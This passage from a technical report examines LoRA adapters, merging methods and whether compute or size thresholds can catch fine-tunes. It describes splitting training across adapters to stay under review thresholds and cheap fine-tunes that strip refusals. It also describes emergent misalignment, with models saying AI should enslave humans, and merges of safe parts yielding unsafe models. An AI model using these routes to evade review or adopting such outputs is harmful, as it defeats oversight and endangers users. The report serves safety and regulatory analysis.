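A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, which is 1/256 of the 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The adapter's size grows in proportion to its rank, so at rank 2,048 it would have as many parameters as the matrix.

Suppose a regulator reviewed every adapter with more than 1% as many parameters as its base model and, for simplicity, that all the model's matrices were 4,096 × 4,096. A rank-64 adapter would be 3.1% of the model's size and need review. Four rank-16 adapters would have the same number of parameters in total, but each would be only 0.8% of the model's size, below the threshold. The developer could train each on a quarter of the data and combine them afterwards, though combining them may reduce performance.

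Although a size limit takes no account of the compute that went into the file, it does restrict how much the adapter can learn.

### How much an adapter can hold

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this limit in bits. They froze several language models and trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Because knowing a language doesn't help predict random tokens, if the trained model could encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the adapter must have stored the difference. They increased the number of sequences until the stored total levelled off, and took the highest total as the adapter's capacity.

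On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. An adapter with about 37,000 parameters stored about 50% more when placed on the model's feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) than when placed on its attention layers (which bring in information from earlier tokens). Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter.

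A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. Tan and colleagues calculate that, at 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes of incompressible data. They did not test a model that large. In the models they did test, the stored totals were still rising when they stopped training, so their figures per parameter for those models are more likely to be too low than too high.

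Ordinary text is much easier to predict than random tokens. Thinking Machines estimated that a model needs to store at most about one bit per token to memorise typical training data. At that rate, 80 million bits is enough to memorise a dataset of 80 million tokens, eight times the size of the modest fine-tune above. Learning a general skill from the data should take fewer bits, since the model doesn't need to remember every example.

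These results also imply that splitting an adapter into smaller ones reduces total capacity. In Tan and colleagues' tests on the 2.2-million-parameter model, capacity grew faster than rank. One rank-16 adapter stored about 670,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter stored about 29,000. Sixteen rank-1 adapters, which have the same total number of parameters as the rank-16 adapter, would therefore hold about 470,000 bits, or 30% less, even if they combined perfectly.

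An adapter that runs out of capacity slows down rather than abruptly ceasing to learn. In Thinking Machines' tests of ranks 1 to 512, the lower-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning at first and then slowed down, sooner at lower ranks. Baseten saw the same pattern in its clinical task, where ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples while ranks of 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning.

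A single adapter trained with supervised learning is unlikely to pass the EU threshold because it can store too little information. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the adapter would have to train on 7.5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. At one bit per token, that is about 5,000 times what a rank-256 adapter could store at 2 bits per parameter, so the developer would do better to train all the weights.

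### Reinforcement learning needs very little room

In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single score, from which Thinking Machines estimate it learns roughly one bit. In one of their experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so it learned at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has nearly ten times as many parameters. They also count 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the results.

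If they are right, even a small adapter could absorb enough training to matter for the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that R1's post-training took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, or 20% of the total. One adapter trained on that scale would stay under the EU's one-third threshold, but two or three together would exceed it, depending on how much compute LoRA saved. This is the most plausible case in which splitting training across adapters would matter under the current EU threshold, and it requires a developer with a great deal of compute.

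*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes much smaller adapters. The method trains only a short list of numbers, shared by many of the model's matrices, that adjusts the directions in which each matrix already acts most strongly. With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The training's contribution to that score is less clear, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The gain is clearer across six sets of maths problems, most of them harder than GSM8K, where the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% from training all 7.6 billion.

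Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at this size and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. They tested only mathematics. Llama models responded less to tiny updates than Qwen models, whose pre-training data may have included similar problems. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to the performance of full fine-tuning.

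A size limit would be nearly useless against adapters like these. Nobody would need to split a 26-byte update, and a limit low enough to catch it would catch every ordinary adapter too. A size limit would work better against adapters that add new facts. When Tan and colleagues planted secret codes in a training set, supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly and so was almost never rewarded for one.

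### Measuring the data

A threshold could also count training tokens or examples. The EU's one-third criterion nearly does this because it reduces to a ratio of tokens, but neither the guidelines nor SB 53 limits the amount of data itself. A developer could easily stay under such a limit by splitting the dataset across more adapters. With a limit of 50 million tokens, Baseten's 180 million could train four adapters on 45 million each.

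Regulators would also have to decide what counts as data. Morris and colleagues' GSM8K training set had 7,500 problems. The model went through them three times and made four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. Regulators would count 7,500 examples if they limited the examples supplied, but up to about 370 million tokens if they limited the tokens processed.

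Neither figure would be a good guide to how much the model had changed. Erben and colleagues describe a further round of training that taught Tülu 405B, the research institute AllenAI's version of Llama 3 405B, to prefer better answers. It used about 150 million tokens and 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around a hundred-thousandth of the original compute, and raised the model's average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2. They also cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose GSM8K score rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% of its original compute. Both fine-tunes would fall far below one third of the original compute, as would the small ones that can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

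## How adapters are combined, and how much of their training survives

Combining adapters takes little compute, but the combined model may keep nearly everything the adapters learned or lose most of it. How much it keeps depends on the method, on what the adapters learned, and on whether the developer trained them separately or one after another.

### Adding adapters to the base model

The simplest method takes the base model's weights and k adapters, and adds each adapter's update at a chosen strength:

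W' = W + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂ + … + αₖBₖAₖ

*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) writes the merge in this form. Each α is a strength the developer picks, and it absorbs the constant γ from the LoRA formula. Researchers call the method task arithmetic because it treats updates as quantities to add, scale or subtract. Setting every α to 1 adds the updates, and setting every α to 1/k averages them. The combined model is no larger than the base model, so it runs just as fast.

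For a model with 8 billion parameters, multiplying out a rank-8 adapter and adding it to the weights takes about 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, roughly the same as training the adapter on four tokens. Testing uses most of the compute, since a developer who wants good values of α has to try several and measure the results.

Rounding can make a merged adapter behave differently from a stacked one. Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so merging can round a small update away. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 fine-tuned checkpoints on 3,406 test prompts. The two versions gave the same answer to 92–99% of the prompts. Most overall scores barely changed, but merging weakened the effect of one training method whose update was small and spread over many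 weights.

### Concatenation and the rank of the sum

Concatenation produces the same update as plain addition but keeps it in adapter form. The developer places the B matrices side by side and the A matrices one above another, which for two adapters gives

[B₁ B₂] × [A₁ above A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

This takes almost no arithmetic, and the output is a single adapter file k times as large as each original.

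The formula also shows how rank adds up. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its columns span. Every column of B₁A₁ is a mixture of the r columns of B₁, so every column of the sum is a mixture of at most k × r columns:

rank(B₁A₁ + … + BₖAₖ) ≤ k × r

The sum reaches this maximum only if the adapters' directions are all independent. For example, the sum of two copies of a rank-r adapter has rank r, not 2r.

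Eight rank-8 adapters can add up to one rank-64 adapter, and any rank-64 update can be split into eight rank-8 updates. The parameter counts also match, because an adapter's size is proportional to its rank. Limiting the rank or file size of each adapter therefore doesn't limit what the combined model can express. It may still limit what the model learns, because eight adapters trained separately are unlikely to add up to the best rank-64 update.

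A limit on the combined update would be much more restrictive. *Compress then Merge* (2026) merged 16 adapters for an image-recognition model into one adapter of rank 16. The base model averaged 71.8 on a scale that measures each task against its own adapter. The best existing method scored 78.0 before its result was cut to rank 16 and about 72.5 afterwards, so the cut removed roughly nine tenths of the gain over the base model. The paper's own method did better, though the difficulty remains. In *HydraOpt* (2025), the best existing way to merge five adapters for a small Llama model into the storage space of one lowered average performance by 13.2%. Keeping about half of the original storage reduced the loss to 1.4%.

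Some software avoids the growth in rank by averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately. With two adapters, this gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms pair half of one adapter with half of the other, though the two halves were not trained to work together. For this reason, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, advise against averaging the halves separately. But Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, found separate averaging a strong baseline when they merged adapters that stored the contents of research papers. Plain concatenation did worst in the same test because it added the updates together at full strength. When they scaled the sum down to an average, it did about as well as separate averaging.

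### TIES and DARE

Suppose three adapters change the same weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2. Adding them changes the weight by +0.6, and averaging them changes it by +0.2. In both cases, the first two adapters cancel all of the third's change and lose part of their own. Several methods try to reduce this interference.

TIES first sets the smallest changes in each adapter's update to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. For each weight, it then picks the sign whose changes have the larger total size, which in the example is positive (0.8 against 0.2). Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, giving +0.4, which keeps most of the other two adapters' changes to this weight but discards the third's.

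DARE deletes a random fraction p of each update and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, half the changes disappear and the others double, so the expected total stays the same. The developer then combines the thinned updates by addition or with TIES. DARE and TIES involve no training and need only the adapters, the base model and a few settings. They take more computation than addition because the computer has to expand each adapter to full size before comparing or deleting entries.

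Because these methods work on individual entries, the rank of the merged update can exceed the k × r bound. For example, a square matrix filled with ones has rank 1, but setting every entry off the diagonal to zero leaves a matrix of full rank. A regulator who measured the rank of a merged update therefore could not reliably infer how many adapters went into it, or how large they were.

No merging method is best for every task. *LoRI* (2025) merged three ordinary LoRA adapters and compared the result with separate adapters trained by the paper's own method. On one measure, the separate adapter scored 43.2, while the merged model scored 36.3 with TIES and 13.0 with concatenation. On another, the separate adapter scored 63.2, and the merged model scored 26.9 with TIES and 54.5 with concatenation. *CT-Merging* (2026) points out that a good average can hide a severe loss on one task.

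### Training one adapter after another

*ReLoRA* (2023) introduced a different procedure, originally to pre-train models with fewer computing resources. The developer trains an adapter, merges it into the weights, starts a new adapter from zero and continues training. Each round can add up to r to the rank of the total update, so a series of small adapters can make a change of higher rank than any one of them could. The output is one ordinary set of weights, and the merges add a trivial amount of compute to the training rounds. The paper reports performance comparable to training all the weights, although a model starting from random values first needed a short period of full training. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) applies the same procedure to a series of tasks, merging after each one, so the total update after t tasks can have rank t × r.

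Here each adapter trains on top of everything merged before it. If the second adapter's training data reveals an error that the first one introduced, training can correct it. Adapters trained separately can't correct each other's errors this way, because they aren't combined until after training. The procedure is more like one long fine-tune with pauses than a combination of independent parts. Its main weakness, which long fine-tunes share, is that later training can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

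### Choosing adapters while the model runs

A developer can also leave the adapters separate and have software, called a router, pick the relevant ones for each input. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects a few adapters and adds their outputs in a weighted sum. This approach produces no new set of model weights, but it requires memory for the whole collection and a selection step for each input. Each active adapter also adds computation, about 0.4% for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8. Merging the selected adapters for each input would also work, but recomputing the model's weights each time would slow it down.

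If the router picks only one adapter at a time, interference cannot occur, but the router can pick the wrong one. Back and colleagues trained 15 adapters, each on one research paper, and asked the model questions about the papers. Always using the right adapter gave the best answers. When a standard text-similarity search chose the adapter, the system did worse than a single adapter trained on all 15 papers. Retrieving three adapters and merging them with TIES did about as well as the single adapter.

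### Four public adapters on one Llama model

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) tested merging adapters that other people had published. They used four adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, covering mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, after excluding two that were defective or made for another base model. The adapters have ranks of 8, 32, 32 and 32, so their sum could have a rank of up to 104. Scores are the share of problems solved on GSM8K, HumanEval (164 programming problems) and MATH-500 (500 harder maths problems).

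| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.154 |
| Plain addition | 0.603 | 0.445 | 0.142 |
| Addition at half strength | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.170 |
| TIES | 0.712 | 0.543 | 0.172 |
| DARE | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.144 |
| MagMax (keeps the largest change to each weight) | 0.685 | 0.524 | 0.168 |

Plain addition lowered scores by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 18 on HumanEval. Halving every adapter's strength or using TIES brought GSM8K back to the base model's level and recovered more than half of the loss on HumanEval. The standard errors are about 1.3 points for GSM8K, 4 for HumanEval and 1.7 for MATH-500, so the differences on MATH-500 could easily be due to chance.

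These results are weaker evidence about splitting than they appear. None of the four adapters clearly improved GSM8K when Aharon and colleagues used it alone, so there was no gain for the merge to preserve. A score near 0.707 means the combined model kept the base model's ability, not that the adapters' training added up. On a small set of practice problems, the best strength for the maths adapter was −0.5, which partly subtracts it.

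The loss from plain addition may not come mainly from interference either. Alone, the code adapter changed the GSM8K score by −2.2 points, the maths adapter by −4.7, the general language adapter by −5.3 and the medical adapter by +1.6. These changes add up to −10.6, almost exactly the loss after merging all four, so the loss may simply be the sum of the adapters' separate effects. The match could be partly luck, given the errors in each figure, and a second experiment did not repeat it. On a Mistral model with two adapters, the separate changes were +2.9 and −13.3 points, a total of −10.4, but plain addition lowered the score by only 5.1. At half strength, the merged model scored 0.492, slightly below the base model's 0.498 and well below the 0.527 that the maths adapter achieved alone, so merging lost the maths adapter's gain.

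The size of an update was a poor predictor of its effect. The general language adapter lowered the GSM8K score about as much as the maths adapter did, although the maths adapter's update was about 15 times as large.

### What changes as the number of adapters grows

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, studied the effect of number more systematically. They trained nine specialist versions of each of several Qwen models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on fields such as algebra, physics and code. They then tested 10,866 merged models on how well they predicted unseen text. On average, the prediction error followed a simple formula:

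error = floor + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists merged, A sets how much merging can gain, and b is a small correction. If b is close to zero, the second term is 50% smaller at k = 2 than at k = 1, and 80% smaller at k = 5. Going from five specialists to nine removes only another 9% of the original amount. Larger models had a lower floor and a smaller second term, so merging worked best on the models that compute thresholds mainly target.

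Wang and colleagues give a statistical explanation: averaging several updates cancels what is specific to each and keeps what they have in common, just as averaging repeated measurements cancels random error. This works well if the specialists share something useful. The nine specialists probably had a good deal in common, because they all learned from step-by-step solutions written by a single model, DeepSeek-R1.

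A more varied collection gains less from merging. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged two to twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of four Llama and Qwen models and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks. With task arithmetic, merging two versions did no better than the base model on average, and merging twelve did about one point better. With TIES, the average gain never reached 0.2 points. Two methods that rearrange the main directions of each update to avoid overlap made the models steadily worse as the number of versions grew. With twelve versions, one lost 2.4 points and the other 5.4. Task arithmetic's one-point gain is small, but the individual versions were on average 1.1 points worse than their base models, so the method recovered something useful from them. The benchmarks measured general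 ability and do not show how well the merged models kept each version's speciality.

In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing what happens when someone downloads strangers' adapters. They collected 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tried to use them on 62 new tasks, with 100 examples of each task. The base model's mean score was 46.7%. Averaging 30 random adapters raised it to 49.6%, and averaging all 958 gave 49.5%. Using the 100 examples to tune each adapter's strength raised it to 65.2%, but training one new adapter on those examples gave 65.7%.

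Adding the new adapter to the pool and tuning again brought the score to 67.5%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the strangers' adapters with random numbers of similar size, the score was still 67.2%, so nearly all of the apparent benefit came from the tuning rather than from the strangers' training. Adapters that the researchers had trained themselves on closely related tasks did help, but the benefit disappeared without the most closely related ones. Some of the public adapters may also have been unsuitable for this base model, since Aharon and colleagues note that the study's checks would not have caught adapters made for an earlier version of Llama.

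### Facts and long training

Averaging preserves much less of what only one adapter has learned. If only one of five adapters has stored a fact, averaging applies that adapter's update at a fifth of its strength, and the other four don't help. Back and colleagues tested this by using TIES to merge between one and five of their adapters for research papers, always including every adapter needed to answer the questions. The answers got steadily worse with each added adapter.

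Training each adapter for longer can make the merged model less accurate. Horoi and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for an image-recognition model on eight tasks and merged them after different amounts of training. With task arithmetic, the model merged after 128 training steps had an average accuracy of 67.0%. After 2,048 steps, the individual adapters' accuracy on their own tasks had risen by about one point to 87.6%, but the merged model's had fallen to 61.1%. With TIES, the merged model's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 50.7%. Adapters for a language model on seven tasks showed the same pattern, with losses of 2 to 10 points depending on the method.

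According to Horoi and colleagues, models in later training mostly memorise unusual examples, which requires changes that are specific to each task and conflict with one another. Over half of the examples that the merged image models forgot were among the hardest 30%. Higher-rank adapters were less affected, so a low limit on each adapter's rank could make it less effective to split training across many adapters, even though their ranks add up when combined.

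This matters for rules that add up the adapters' training compute. The image adapters trained for 2,048 steps used 16 times as much compute as those trained for 128, but produced a worse merged model. Erben and colleagues warn that summed compute overstates the gain from merging. Their warning applies especially here, because beyond a certain point, further training raises the sum but lowers the merged model's performance.

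### Split training compared with one joint fine-tune

Splitting a fine-tune into many small adapters loses the least training when the developer trains them in sequence, because each round starts from the previous result and the total update can grow as large as the training requires. A rule that treated every round as a separate modification would fail to cover the rounds together as what is in substance a single fine-tune.

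Wang and colleagues trained specialists in parallel on related skills and found that the merged model approached the performance of one model fine-tuned on all the fields together. The merge itself took almost no computing time, although someone still had to train the specialists. Merging probably loses less performance if one developer plans for it. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) describes a training method that makes adapters easier to combine. It raised the average accuracy of a merged Llama 2 model on nine language tasks from 47.2% to 58.5%. Unconnected developers who publish adapters for their own purposes have no reason to coordinate in this way.

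Several small adapters can store separate bodies of facts better than one large adapter, provided that each question needs only one of them. Back and colleagues divided a fictional phone book of 64,000 tokens among eight rank-4 adapters and compared them with one rank-32 adapter trained on the whole book, with the same total number of parameters. The single adapter ran out of capacity, while the eight kept high accuracy when the researchers always activated the right one. Tan and colleagues' finding that sixteen rank-1 adapters hold less than one rank-16 adapter seems to conflict with this result. But Back and colleagues measured how much text an adapter could recall accurately and found that the most efficient rank was about 4, so adapters of very low or very high rank may both waste parameters.

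The advantage disappears when an answer draws on several parts of a text. For questions about long stories, Back and colleagues trained one adapter on each passage and another on the whole text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the whole-text adapter scored 27.1 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 20.0 for choosing one passage's adapter for each question and 22.4 for merging the three most relevant. On multiple-choice questions about articles, where the evidence is usually in one place, the three merged adapters matched the single one at 42.4%.

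For ordinary collections of tasks, a developer who has all the data gains little in performance from dividing it among several adapters. *From Isolation to Alignment* (2025) found that a single higher-rank adapter was competitive with several more complex multi-adapter designs of comparable size. A developer might still prefer separate adapters for convenience, as the hospital group did when it trained a new one for each kind of document.

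The most important case under the EU's one-third threshold is reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, divided between two or three adapters. Training the adapters in sequence should preserve most of the result, for the reasons above. It is harder to predict whether the gains from separately trained adapters would add up. Morris and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can work through very small updates, and a reasoning style that several adapters share should survive averaging better than facts do. But Wang and colleagues trained their specialists on written solutions, not by trial and error, so their results are only indirect evidence about adapters trained with reinforcement learning.

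## What fine-tuning and merging do to safety behaviour

Companies that release chat models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid deceiving or harming users. This safety behaviour depends on the same weights as the model's other abilities, so later fine-tuning can weaken it even when nobody intends that. A compute threshold would guard against this if large fine-tunes did more damage than small ones, but most of the evidence suggests otherwise. Reviewing adapters one at a time would be enough if a combined model were always about as safe as its parts, which is true only in some cases.

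### Ten examples and five updates

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a little fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave each model 330 requests that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers graded 5.

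Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Ten examples also raised Llama 2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, with only five updates to its weights. Llama 2's rate was 80.3% with 50 examples and 80.0% with 100, so the effect levelled off at a tiny amount of compute. If the examples averaged 200 tokens, five passes through ten of them would total 10,000 tokens. Llama 2 was pre-trained on 2 trillion, so the fine-tuning would have used about one 200-millionth of the pre-training compute.

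Harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less than ten harmful examples did. One pass through Alpaca, a popular set of thousands of everyday instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. More passes did not necessarily raise the rate further.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns other things, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also treats the loss of safety behaviour as forgetting. It reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B answered harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on harmless maths, sentiment or programming data.

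### The same amount of training with different results

Later experiments examined the effects of training content and training quantity separately. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used two harmless datasets of 14,624 examples each, saved a version after each of five passes through the data, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled. The number rose substantially in every case after fine-tuning, and with more passes it either rose further or stayed level.

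Fraser and colleagues then had the Llama model write its own answers to the questions in the datasets, and fine-tuned it on those instead of the human-written ones. This did far less harm, and with one dataset the model became slightly safer after the first pass. The questions, the number of examples and the training method were the same, so they conclude that the content or format of the data is probably the main cause of the harm.

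Chance also affects safety behaviour. Fraser and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. After four passes through the same data, a Llama model trained with one seed fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests, while one trained with another seed and the same compute fulfilled 82%.

Differences between harmless datasets can be much larger. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples. With one selection of examples, the model then answered more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for a random selection of the same size. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divided one harmless dataset into five parts by predicted risk and fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on each. The share of harmful requests the model answered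 fell steadily from the riskiest part to the safest. A lower learning rate, which makes each update to the weights smaller, also reduced this share. At the lowest rate, the model answered 13.9% of harmful requests even after training on the riskiest part. Changing the learning rate does not change how many FLOP training takes.

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained Google's small Gemma-3-1B model on about 262,000 examples meant to teach it to refuse disguised harmful requests. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 28.7% to 88.0%. A regulator who ranked fine-tunes by compute would review this safety training long before the ten-example fine-tune that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

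### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Some fine-tunes change far more than the behaviour they target. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of writing code with security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

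Betley and colleagues also trained models in a very similar way on secure code, and these did not develop the broad misbehaviour. Stopping training early would not be a simple remedy, because the broad misbehaviour and the narrow skill did not develop in clearly separate stages.

Emergent misalignment also differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured. The models trained to write insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Other models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned to comply with such requests did not misbehave broadly. A reviewer who tests only refusals could therefore pass a model that gives dangerous advice to people who asked for nothing harmful.

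Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, using the same settings throughout. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data.

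The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment. Both models in each pair were trained for one pass on the same prompts, so their training compute could have differed only because of the length of the answers. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so the individual scores are uncertain. They also found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways, so a single score may not show the problem that matters most for a particular use.

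Adapter size, like compute, is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning will change a model's safety behaviour. Domingues and colleagues note that earlier researchers produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the effect is. They reproduced it in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, using rank-1 and rank-32 adapters, and then tried to reverse it by training on good advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to restore the model and protect it against a second round of bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. This sensitivity to superficial features of the data makes it hard to predict how much misalignment a fine-tune will cause. It also makes it unlikely that regulators can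 find an amount of compute below which fine-tuning is safe.

### What a merged model inherits

In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues found that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the merged model, as Choudhary and colleagues recount. More recent measurements suggest that the effect depends on what the other models have learned.

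Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, merged adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical or financial advice. Each adapter had learned one narrow kind of bad advice but also made the model misbehave broadly. They merged pairs of adapters by weighted average, varying the weight of the second adapter. The second was either another misaligned adapter or a harmless one scaled to match the size of the first. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained. For two misaligned adapters, 100% would mean that the merged model misbehaved as often as the weighted average of their separate rates predicts.

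| Share of the second adapter | Qwen2.5-14B, second adapter misaligned | Qwen2.5-14B, second adapter harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, second adapter misaligned | Llama 3.1 8B, second adapter harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 0% |

Merging two misaligned adapters produced a misaligned model at every ratio, even though they were trained on different kinds of bad advice. Mixing in an equal share of a harmless adapter removed nearly all the broad misalignment.

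The narrow harm lasted longer than the broad misalignment. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the mix on the Qwen model, the model kept only 10% of the medical adapter's broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two for four adapters at seven ratios each. The narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 cases, and the broad behaviour in none. Someone who tested such a merge only with general questions could conclude that it was safe when it still gave dangerous medical advice.

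The merging method also affects how much misbehaviour remains. With a harmless adapter at a 10% share on the Qwen model, simple averaging kept 85% of the broad misalignment, while TIES kept 48%. TIES also removed more of the narrow behaviour. When Zhou and Rodolà did not scale the second adapter, an adapter with a strong aligning effect removed both kinds of misbehaviour at a share of only 10%.

All these merges are averages, so the misaligned adapter loses strength as the other adapter's share grows. Stacking adapters, or adding them at full strength, does not weaken any of them in this way, so the harmless adapters might give much less protection. Zhou and Rodolà also relied on language models to judge the answers, although a human who checked 62 answers agreed with the main judge 90% of the time.

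The results suggest that testing individual adapters is most useful when one developer splits a single fine-tune among them. Adapters trained on portions of the same data are likely to share any problem that data causes, so the problem should appear in tests of each adapter as well as in the merged model. Adapters from unrelated developers are less likely to share a problem. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one adapter describes the merged model only if the other adapters share the audited behaviour.

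### When the parts pass and the whole does not

Many ordinary merges appear to be harmless. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five task-specific models in all ten possible pairs and tested the merged models on a standard set of openly harmful requests. They answered almost none of them. This evidence is useful but limited, because the original models were well aligned and openly harmful requests are the easiest to refuse.

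Merging can also destroy a safety skill that one of the original models had. Choudhary and colleagues trained a second version of Gemma, alongside the one they had trained to refuse, to sort medical requests into four levels of harm. It did this correctly 77.0% of the time. They then merged the two versions by four methods. The merged models still refused 81–85% of disguised harmful requests, but none classified more than 12.9% of the medical requests correctly, whereas random guessing would get about 25% right.

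The two sets of changes hardly conflicted, because they pointed in almost unrelated directions. But the changes from refusal training were four to five times as large in each layer, partly because that training used about 29 times as much data. When Choudhary and colleagues matched the amounts of data, three of the four merging methods still lost the classification skill. The fourth, which combines DARE and TIES, recovered some of it, reaching 20.0% accuracy, but the merged model's refusal rate fell to 29.2%. With the same two models, TIES alone kept a refusal rate of 69.2%. Testing the models separately could not have predicted both results, because only the merging method differed. The study covers one small model and full fine-tunes, so the figures may not carry over to adapters for larger models.

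Developers can also weaken a model's safety training by merging the finished model with its pre-trained version. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with their pre-trained versions. Safety scores on a toxic-language test fell to about the level of the pre-trained models, while scores on a hazardous-knowledge test barely changed. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk when the pre-trained model is already public, because anyone could use that model directly. This argument is reasonable for merges of those two versions, but it does not cover adapters that add new behaviour.

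Adapters leave the base model's weights in place, so merging several adapters does not average away the model's safety training in the same way. The adapters can still override that training, as the fine-tuning experiments show.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) showed that merging models that individually pass safety checks can produce a model that fails them. It tested nine language models with four merging methods.

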